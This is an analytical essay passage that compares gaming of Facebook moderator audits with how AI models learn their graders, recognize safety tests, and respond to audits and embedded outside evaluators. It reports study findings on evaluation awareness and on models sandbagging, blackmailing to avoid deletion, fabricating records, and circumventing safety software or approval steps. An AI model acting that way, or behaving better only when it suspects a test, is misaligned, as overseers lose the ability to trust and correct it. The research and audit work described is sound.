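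There is also a good case for explicit rules, and much of it appears in the constitution itself. People can see in advance what a rule requires, violations are easier to identify, and nobody has to trust the good sense of whoever follows it. Firm rules also make it harder for a manipulative user to argue for an exception. For these reasons, Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for severe cases. Facebook had similar reasons for wanting rules that left moderators little discretion.

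Rules make grading more reliable too. Graders can agree more easily on whether a response recommended seeing a doctor than on whether it showed good judgment. The strong grader agreed with its panel on about 92 percent of rubric criteria, while OpenAI's labelers agreed on about 73 percent of overall preferences. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and AI models may share blind spots, but the difference is in the expected direction.

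Clear rules therefore reduce the grader's mistakes, but they don't help with cases they leave out. Reasons cover more situations, but if developers score a model on how well it acted on those reasons, the score depends more on the grader's judgment, so the model may still learn the grader instead of the standard.

### Models have no job to lose

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that any moderators who gamed their scores did so because they were afraid of being fired, while a model has no job to lose and so has no motive to please an auditor.

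But a model can learn to match its grader without having a motive to. Suppose a vendor's moderators never think about their scores. Some happen to read the policy as the auditors do, and others read it differently but just as sensibly. If the vendor dismisses the lowest scorers every month and hires replacements at random, after a few years most of its moderators will share the auditors' reading, even though none of them tried to predict the auditors' decisions. Training selects among a single model's habits in the same way, by strengthening those that score well.

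Training can quickly spread a behavior that the grader rewards. Suppose a model claims in 5 percent of its responses to have checked its work, whether or not it has. If each round of training multiplies the odds of that claim by 1.1 because the grader rewards it, the claim will appear in 95 percent of responses after 62 rounds. If the claim starts in only one response in 10,000, reaching 95 percent will take 128 rounds. If it never appears, the grader can't reward it and it won't spread.

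The last case may explain the two combinations in which Wang and colleagues' model failed to exploit the planted bias. The researchers suspect that the behavior was too rare in those settings for the model to find it during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, makes a related distinction. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its grader. A model that does reason about its grader can adapt to a new one. The objection somewhat weakens predictions about this second kind of model, which resembles a moderator studying his auditor. The o3 results suggest that such models exist, but training would still favor narrow tricks even if they didn't.

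The comparison is weaker in other respects. A moderator could learn an auditor's preference from one conversation, or hear about it from a colleague, while a model in training usually has to produce the behavior by chance first. But training applies far more pressure. Miguel got 50 or 60 marks a week, about 3,000 a year. The medical training set in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had 12,519 prompts, and the model went through it five times, with several graded responses to each prompt.

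A model also can't confront its grader in person or appeal a score. It can, however, make a kind of appeal in advance by assuring the grader that its response is correct.

The most important difference is that AI developers have correct answers for some tasks, while Facebook had none for its posts. Wen and colleagues got much better results when they trained on correct answers instead of on approval. Developers can also discard a badly trained model and start again with a better grader. These advantages are greatest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. They are much smaller for honesty or for the treatment of someone in distress, where a developer still has to rely on somebody's judgment of the right response.

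## AI models that recognize when they are being audited

Facebook audited a sample of ordinary work Miguel had already done, so he couldn't take extra care with the audited posts. Behavioral audits of AI models usually rely on staged scenarios, which may include a fictional company, fabricated emails and an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. A model that recognizes the staging can behave well during the test and differently in real use.

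The accounts from Phoenix, Tampa and Dublin therefore offer almost no direct evidence about this failure. The English hospitals that reportedly added staff when the government measured their waiting times are a closer comparison, but they knew the dates in advance, whereas a model has to infer from the situation whether it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks, or it might notice the test and behave no differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the ability to recognize a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

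### Asking, reading and steering

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues first did this systematically in 2025, using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task.

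*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarizes those results and repeats the exercise with 12 newer models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not measure progress precisely.

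A score in this range still allows many false alarms. If a model's estimates of whether it is being tested follow normal distributions of equal width for tests and real conversations, a score of 0.88 means that a model flagging 80 percent of tests also flags 20 percent of real conversations. A model that behaved well whenever it flagged a conversation as a test would therefore behave well in one out of five real conversations too.

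Asking may also make a model suspicious, and nobody has tested whether models answer honestly. Every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so the judges were partly reacting to the writer's style rather than to the transcript's purpose.

A model can recognize a test from its setting or from the task it is given. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these two cues for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran it on ordinary tasks taken from their own staff's use of the real one. They then showed models a real transcript beside a simulated one. The best model identified the simulation 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

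When the researchers used the same simulation to give models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they asked judged the result to be more like a test than real use. The task was unconvincing even though the setting was realistic. More realistic software can't fully solve this, because the worst risks arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test when offered it.

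Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning, the text it writes while working toward an answer. In the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1 percent for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling these tests from real use.

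Remarks are therefore only a lower bound on recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition inside six openly available models. They compared each model's internal activity after a prompt announcing a real user with its activity after one announcing an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a direction along which to place any new prompt. In every model, the best layer separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7.

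At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The prompts that looked most like tests internally were not reliably the ones that drew a remark, and the correlation between the two measures was always below 0.19. This doesn't prove that the models silently suspected a test, because the internal signal may partly reflect other ways in which benchmark questions differ from everyday chat.

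To find out whether recognizing a test changes how a model behaves, researchers have to alter that recognition. One method, called steering, adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal activations while it writes. Hua et al., in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model they had given a known fault, which was to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, mainly when it recognized a test. When they suppressed its awareness of the test, it wrote code as it would have for a real user. They had computed the direction from the original model, before training the fault into it, which matters because a developer checking for such a fault wouldn't know what to look for.

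Steering is the closest thing researchers have to the no-audit test of whether a moderator would decide differently if nobody checked. But it can also damage a model. When Heidari and colleagues steered one too strongly, it returned empty responses, so strange behavior after steering may only mean that the model is no longer working properly.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for example by lying to a supervisor or deliberately failing a test of their abilities. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini principles against such conduct and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

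The trained models also remarked more often that someone was testing them. To see whether this affected their behavior, the researchers added such remarks to the models' reasoning or removed them, then let the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning mentioned a test and more often when it didn't. Apollo Research and OpenAI concluded that recognizing tests might explain part of the improvement.

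Increased test recognition probably does not explain the whole fall in o3's rate of covert action, from 13 to 0.4 percent. Suppose that o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognized, and that training changed only how many tests it recognized. The share of unrecognized tests would then have had to shrink by a factor of more than 30. Even if o3 had recognized no tests before training, it would have had to recognize about 97 percent of them afterward. This is possible, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, but such a large increase is unlikely.

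OpenAI later traced o3's remarks to a stage of training that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During that stage, which included no alignment scenarios, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, so o3 had not started talking about alignment tests everywhere.

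The model's conduct did not improve as it got better at recognizing tests, and in several scenarios misconduct stayed about as common or increased. This is strong evidence that recognizing a test doesn't make a model behave well unless it also knows, or cares, what the testers want. Later safety training may have taught o3 how to behave in scenes it had already learned to recognize, and may also have taught it to behave well in general, with reminders of a test making it a little more careful.

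### Three explanations of a better result

A developer who trains a model and then gets a better audit result could be seeing better conduct everywhere, better conduct in tests only, or better recognition of tests by a model that already behaved well in the ones it noticed. All three can produce exactly the same result. The rate of misconduct in an audit is

audit misconduct = p × r + (1 − p) × u

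*p* is the share of tests that the model recognizes, *r* is its rate of misconduct in those tests, and *u* is its rate in the tests it mistakes for real use. The invented example below shows three ways that training could cut audit misconduct from 20 to 5 percent. The last column assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test and that it behaves in real use as it does in tests it fails to recognize.

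| Explanation | Tests recognized (p) | Misconduct when recognized (r) | Misconduct when not (u) | Misconduct in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better conduct everywhere | Any share | 20% → 5% | 20% → 5% | 20% → 5% |
| Better conduct in tests only | 75% → 75% | 20% → 0% | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| Better recognition | 20% → 80% | 0% → 0% | 25% → 25% | 25% → 25% |

The people who use the model benefit only if its conduct has improved everywhere. In that case, the model should also do better in tests it doesn't recognize, and suppressing its awareness of being tested should make little difference. If its conduct has improved only in tests, suppression should bring the old misconduct back. If it has become better at recognizing tests, suppression should also bring misconduct back, but suppression before training should have had a similar effect in the tests the model already recognized.

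These predictions are less clear when a model mistakes real conversations for tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, but would misbehave in 20 percent of real conversations if it recognized them all as real. If it mistook a fifth of real conversations for tests, it would misbehave in 16 percent of them. Users would benefit, but the benefit would disappear as the model got better at distinguishing tests from real use.

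The explanations can also combine, and the mix can differ between scenarios. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its abilities training with the released version, counting how often each reasoned about grading or oversight from outside the story, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. If better recognition were the cause, metagaming should have risen. The drop in both suggests better conduct, unless the model had learned not to state such reasoning. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which happened.

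In another scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a test would stop the company from releasing it. Metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misconduct, which here meant deliberately scoring low, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Misconduct rose along with attention to the test because the test itself gave the model a reason to fail.

### When recognition makes conduct worse

In *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Google DeepMind reports finding something similar in its Gemini models. The paper describes three sets of scenarios. In the first, the model can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. In the second, it can finish office tasks only by cutting ethical corners, such as inventing missing patient records before an audit. In the third, it has to guess a secret number but could open the file that contains it.

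Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as contrived as it did overall. Its behavior depended more on what it thought the scenario was for. It behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a story. In one case it identified "a classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

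Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have shown that these interpretations caused the misconduct. A model inclined to cheat might also be inclined to call the scene a puzzle. But if its account is right, an audit can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Training could then improve the audit result by teaching the model to treat strange scenes as safety tests rather than puzzles, without changing how it would behave in a real office where no one was testing it. Gemini's misconduct could still do harm, because real situations can also seem like puzzles.

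### What Anthropic found in its 2026 models

Evaluation awareness has already undermined some safety tests. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld its full findings on how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Because the model so often said it was being tested, Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how the model would act in a real emergency. Heidari and colleagues cite a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model for the same reason.

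Newer models still show signs of recognizing tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behavior had so far been modest. Anthropic also found significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unspoken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's remarks about testing were in line with those of previous models. That is not very reassuring, because such remarks reveal little about whether a model recognizes a test.

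Anthropic therefore also examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into plain sentences. One test simulated months of conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. Mythos 5.1 handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. The conversation never mentioned grading, but the tool's output repeatedly described it as a graded exercise.

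In other cases the model internally treated a scene as fake, apparently understood that the test was whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A model performing for its examiners would probably have refused, so these cases count against the idea that recognizing a test reliably produces good behavior. They can't show how common either pattern is, because Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The internal readings also came from an early version of the model, and the tool's sentences can be wrong.

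Steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested gives a better idea of how much that awareness matters. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, according to a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made that model more willing to help with harmful requests but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

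That pattern is hard to explain with a single cause. Some of Mythos Preview's good conduct on harmful requests seems to have depended on recognizing the test, but most of its good conduct on deception probably didn't, unless the steering failed to remove that recognition. A related critique on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that reading a model's reasoning misses whatever the model never writes down.

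### The case for better conduct

The ordinary explanation for a better audit result is that training worked, and it deserves more weight than a list of the model's remarks about being tested might suggest. Many test scenes are contrived, so a capable model should notice something odd about them. Noticing may not change what the model does, just as a person who returns a lost wallet while suspecting a television prank might well have returned it anyway.

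*A Calibrated Instrument* also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behavior. This seems to conflict with the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, where researchers edited the models' reasoning and found that such remarks did change behavior. Both findings could hold if the effect varies by model and type of test. Editing a model's reasoning can also make it give weight to a thought it would otherwise have disregarded.

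Souly and colleagues tested four models and found that none sabotaged safety research. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 said nothing about a test in most cases, and they did not sabotage the research in those cases either. The researchers caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident of escaping notice, and a model that suspects a test has less reason to be confident. The result is good evidence against frequent, careless sabotage but weak evidence against rare, careful sabotage.

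The best evidence would come from real use, where the three explanations lead to different predictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model had the best results to date on the company's automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. In that use, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety software or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses, a rate Anthropic calls comparable to Mythos 5's.

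The audit result improved while the rate of misconduct found by monitoring stayed the same, which could mean that conduct improved only in tests. But the monitoring covers a few rare kinds of misconduct, while the audit scores dozens of traits, including honesty and willingness to help with fraud. A moderate improvement would also be hard to see in a rate already below one in 10,000, and monitoring can miss misconduct that a model hides well.

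The audit and real use matched more closely on one behavior. The September audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get around steps that required a person's approval, and monitoring of real internal use found the same habit.

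## Audits that are harder to game

At Facebook's vendors, one auditor decided whether a moderator had made an error, every error counted equally, and a moderator could lose his job over a few errors in a week. A vendor or platform could change any of these arrangements, but each change would have drawbacks, and people could learn to game most of the changes too.

### Blind review and panels

In a blind double review, the auditor labels the post without seeing the moderator's decision. If the two labels match, the decision stands. If they differ, three other auditors label the post, also blind, and the majority decides. This would stop auditors from going along with the moderator's answer, and a moderator's score would no longer depend on one person's reading of the policy. It would also make lobbying less useful, since no single auditor could give the point back.

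If moderators and auditors disagree on 8 percent of posts, four or five posts in a sample of 55 decisions go to the panel, and the vendor needs about 68 reviews instead of 55. But the panel would never see the heroin sale that Miguel and his auditor both allowed. Also sending the panel a random tenth of the matching decisions would raise the total to about 83 reviews, 50 percent more than the vendor does now.

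Auditors who work together could still develop their own interpretation of a rule and apply it on every panel. Drawing panels from another site would help, unless both sites had learned the same mistake in training.

Another way to avoid a local reading of the policy is what TSPA calls reverse quality sampling. The platform decides the correct answers for some posts in advance and slips those posts into the ordinary queue. The answers can come from the people who wrote the policy. TSPA warns that these posts must look exactly like real ones, which is difficult when moderators also check a user's history, and that old examples may not resemble what moderators are seeing now. A moderator who spots a planted post can take special care over it or tell colleagues the answer.

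### Changing what counts as an error

Weighting errors by harm would make a missed drug sale count more than a wrong reason code. But weights also change how moderators handle doubtful posts. If a moderator loses ten points for missing a drug sale and one for a wrongful removal, he can protect his score by removing any post with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being a drug sale. That is the right policy if a missed sale does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal. If the platform has underestimated the harm of wrongful removals, moderators will remove too many posts and be rewarded for it.

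Weights also make a small sample less reliable, because a week's 55 decisions may include one very serious post or none. The platform could audit a larger share of serious posts, but this would take more auditor time.

Ambiguous rules limit how high a moderator can score. To address this, the vendor could leave posts that split the audit panel out of the moderator's score and send them to the platform's policy team. In the earlier example, where auditors split on 15 percent of posts, a flawless moderator's average would rise from 94 to 100 percent.

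The platform would still have to rule on contested posts eventually, or users would get different treatment for similar posts. Calling a post contested would also become the easiest way to end an argument about it. The platform could watch for this by comparing the share of contested posts under each rule across vendors. If auditors at every vendor split on a rule, it probably needs rewriting, but if only one vendor's auditors find it unclear, they may be protecting their colleagues' scores.

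Reporting a confidence interval with each score would help account for chance in the weekly sample. A vendor could agree to act only when the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies below the target. With a 95 percent target and a sample of 55 decisions, action would require seven errors, whereas three are now enough to miss the target. A moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 95 percent would then face action in about 2 percent of weeks.

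However, weak moderators would escape notice for longer. A moderator whose true accuracy is 90 percent would make seven or more errors in only 31 percent of weeks. Judging four weeks together raises the chance of catching him to about 78 percent, but the vendor would have to pay for a larger sample to get a test that is both fair and quick.

Intervals also create a new way to game the audit. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, so a vendor that audited very few decisions would almost never have to act. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about platforms and recommend that someone outside the organization set the sample size in advance.

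### Separating the score from pay

A vendor could use audit results only for coaching and base bonuses and dismissals on something else. Moderators would then have less reason to dispute every point, and auditors could mark errors without threatening anyone's income.

But the stakes may also make people pay attention. Review had no measurable effect on decisions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges could ignore it. In English hospitals, reported waiting times fell once managers' jobs depended on them.

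A compromise would be to draw two samples of moderators' decisions. Auditors would discuss the first with the moderator and withhold the results from his managers. The platform's own employees would mark the second without knowing who made the decisions, and use it to judge the site as a whole.

The vendor would still want a good result for the site, so its supervisors might press auditors for the coaching marks or push moderators in other ways. It would also need another basis for dismissing people who were bad at the job, and a supervisor's opinion could be less fair than a score.

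### The case for ending outsourcing

Barrett proposes a bigger change. He wants Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to gradually hire moderators directly, many of them from the vendors' existing staff, with suitable salaries and benefits. He argues that platforms have pushed a central part of their business to the margins, and that the resulting chaos at work, including constant disputes with auditors, makes moderators' decisions worse. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told him that outsourcing gives the companies "plausible deniability". Barrett also wants the companies to double the number of moderators, so that each has more time for difficult posts, and to put one senior official in charge.

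Facebook replies that vendors give it people who speak many languages, coverage across time zones and the ability to change staffing quickly. Barrett accepts the argument about staffing, but that flexibility makes moderators' jobs insecure, so each point on their accuracy scores matters more. The argument about languages is weaker. Barrett wants the platforms to hire local speakers as full-time employees in countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, and they can do this without a vendor, although a vendor with an office there can probably recruit faster.

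Direct employment would be expensive. If Facebook had raised the salaries of 15,000 moderators from the $28,800 paid in Phoenix to FanBase's average of $90,000, its annual wage bill would have grown by about $920 million, even without doubling the staff. This figure is somewhat too high, because many moderators live in countries with lower wages and Facebook would have stopped paying the vendors' profit margins.

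Hiring moderators directly would remove the conflict of interest of vendors grading their own work, and moderators could ask questions of the people who write the rules. But direct hiring alone would not make the score harder to game, as the rushed reviews at the video platform suggest.

Barrett also likes Facebook's suggestion that governments oversee the prevalence of harmful content, meaning how often people see it after moderators have done their work. Moderators can't improve that figure by arguing with an auditor. But someone still has to decide which sampled posts are harmful, and a platform could lower the figure by narrowing its definition of harmful content.

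### What successful appeals reveal

Meta is moving away from vendors, mostly by replacing their work with AI, which makes checking automated removals more important. In November 2026, Agarwal and two colleagues, all from Meta, proposed a way to check them using records that platforms already keep.

When a user appeals and the platform restores the post, the platform is admitting that the removal was wrong, provided that the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same rule. Successful appeals therefore set a floor under the number of wrongful removals. There may be many more, since not everyone appeals, but there can't be fewer. In symbols, with *D* for removals, *R* for reversals and *e* for the share of reversals that were themselves unjustified:

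share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − e) × R / D

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, then removes one million posts. The promise allows 30,000 mistakes. If the platform reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal, it has broken its promise unless at least 17,000 of those reversals, or just over 36 percent, were unjustified.

Appeals data give a valid floor for the number of mistakes even if people who appeal are not typical, which is the usual objection to using the data. An atypical group would make an estimate of the total unreliable, but mistakes that nobody appeals can only raise the total above that floor. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal. In this example, the breach would show after about 64 percent of the reversals had come in, and a platform heading for 150,000 reversals would see it after 20 percent.

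A similar calculation can be done for posts that wrongly stay up, which Meta's published precision figures don't measure. Suppose users' reports lead the platform to remove 140,000 posts that it had missed. Even if all of its one million original removals were correct, it had caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7 percent. This calculation is valid only if the million includes every correct removal by any of the platform's systems.

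Agarwal and colleagues also explain why a platform can't replace the fixed error budget with an upper limit taken from its own audit. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the limit rises along with the mistakes, so the alarm almost never sounds. An alarm would mean that something was wrong with the audit or the records, and would not be evidence of bad moderation.

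The check remains theoretical, and according to the proposal, when it does find a breach, the most likely explanation will often be poor bookkeeping. For example, a table of restored posts might mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after a software fault. The check was designed for automated removals, but its logic could extend to a vendor's error marks. If auditors mark 6 percent of a moderator's decisions wrong and later reverse two thirds of those marks, they have admitted to mistakes on 4 percent of the decisions. They would have missed a 98 percent accuracy target of their own, unless more than half of the reversals were concessions to pressure.

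The check also can't show that moderation is good. A platform may have few reversals because it makes few mistakes, because users don't bother to appeal, or because the software and the second reviewer misapply a rule in the same way. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, reversals can't exceed a 3 percent budget, however bad the removals are. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such cases as uninformative instead of counting them as passes.

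It is also easy to silence. A platform that grants fewer appeals will have fewer reversals, without correcting a single wrongful removal.

European law makes this worse by leaving "accuracy" undefined. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the official template asks for accuracy, precision and recall, with the method used to calculate them. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the template specifies what data platforms must use to calculate accuracy. A platform could re-review a random sample of removals, which is expensive. It could also define accuracy as the share of decisions that it didn't overturn on appeal, which costs almost nothing. Appeals could then no longer serve as a check on the accuracy figure, because the figure would be calculated from them, and the platform could improve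 it by rejecting more appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so there may be no promised level of accuracy to check.

### Audits that a model hasn't trained on

For AI models, the simplest protection is to keep some audits out of training, because a model can't learn the quirks of scenarios and graders that never affected its rewards. The drawback is that the developer gives up useful training material.

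Even if a developer keeps an audit out of training, they can still fit a model to it by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose 20 versions of a model all misbehave in 5 percent of situations, and the developer tests each on 200 held-out scenarios. On average, the best-scoring version will misbehave in about 2.4 percent of them, entirely by luck. Developers therefore need a second held-out audit for the version they choose, and new scenarios from time to time.

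Tests drawn from real use would be harder for a model to recognize. Developers can replay real tasks in a simulation, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its staff's coding work, or monitor what models do in ordinary use. Monitoring is the nearest equivalent to Facebook's random sample of finished decisions, but it raises privacy problems and is slow to find rare misconduct. Even if a monitor that misses nothing finds no misconduct in 30,000 typical responses, the true rate could be as high as about one in 10,000.

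Using varied graders makes it less useful to learn any one grader's habits. If each of three graders wrongly passes 20 percent of bad responses, and their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to pass a response cuts the share of bad responses that get through to 0.8 percent. Running three graders costs more, however, and the panel also fails more good responses. If each grader wrongly fails 5 percent of good responses, the panel will fail about 14 percent of them.

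The gain disappears if the graders make the same mistakes, which is plausible when developers build them from similar models. In that case 20 percent of bad responses still get through, and the model can learn which ones.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers can also let outsiders do the audits. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before then, and because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

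Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, one of Facebook's moderation vendors. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, although it said that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs, and Accenture doesn't obviously meet that standard.

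The October update also announced access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six of its staff work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four organizations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Apollo Research had worked with the company before. The other two were Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

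| Auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who can change the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's auditors in Phoenix | Cognizant, which Facebook pays | A sample of moderators' decisions | The auditor can reverse a mark, and Facebook can overrule it; no public report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Internal data and tools, and interviews with staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
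| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A few models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

The nonprofits are more independent than Cognizant's auditors were, because they don't work for a company that gains from a good result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic that included about 15 staff interviews. But an evaluator that works for free still depends on the company for access, and might soften a report to be invited back.

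METR's first reports give some evidence that this hasn't happened. They covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than model behavior, but they tested the same publishing terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but publicly disagreed with the company by writing that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nothing in the accounts from Phoenix suggests that an auditor could have published a disagreement with Cognizant.

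Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help Anthropic's competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, which is much better than silence, but outsiders can't check those conclusions without the evidence behind them.

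The terms at OpenAI are more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will, however, publish what it asked for and what it got. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those about internal-only models. This is a useful safeguard, but the public won't see those results.

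Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, but Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it gives less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

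Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that only two of the four evaluating organizations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that evaluators learn about their blind spots from such conversations. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

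### Training on an audit or learning from it

When an evaluator finds a fault, the developer will want to train it out of the model, and leaving a dangerous fault in place just to preserve a test would be irresponsible. But once the developer trains on an audit, a better result on it is weaker evidence that the model behaves better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this complaint about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, since it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

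The developer can get some of both by dividing the audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of 1,000 scenarios. The developer trains it on 800 of them and holds out the other 200. Misconduct then falls to 2 percent on the training scenarios and 12 percent on the held-out ones. The 12 percent is the fairer estimate of how the model would behave in new scenarios of the same kind. Training reduced misconduct somewhat in general, but much of the improvement on the 800 scenarios was specific to them.

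With 200 scenarios, that estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Holding out 500 would reduce the margin to 2.8 points but leave 300 fewer scenarios to train on. The held-out scenarios can also be reused only a limited number of times, because if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the 12 percent figure falls, it is fitting the model to them too.

New scenarios don't fully solve the problem if the grader stays the same, because a model that has learned the grader's habits will still apply what it learned, as a moderator could with new posts. A fresh audit therefore also needs a different grader, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

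Outside evaluators face the same trade-off whenever a company acts on their findings. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. That is a good use of an audit, but it makes Goodfire's tests less suitable for judging the resulting models. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI has by then trained on the failures found in the first assessment, Transluce will have to find out whether the model has improved more broadly or has only become better at passing Transluce's tests.
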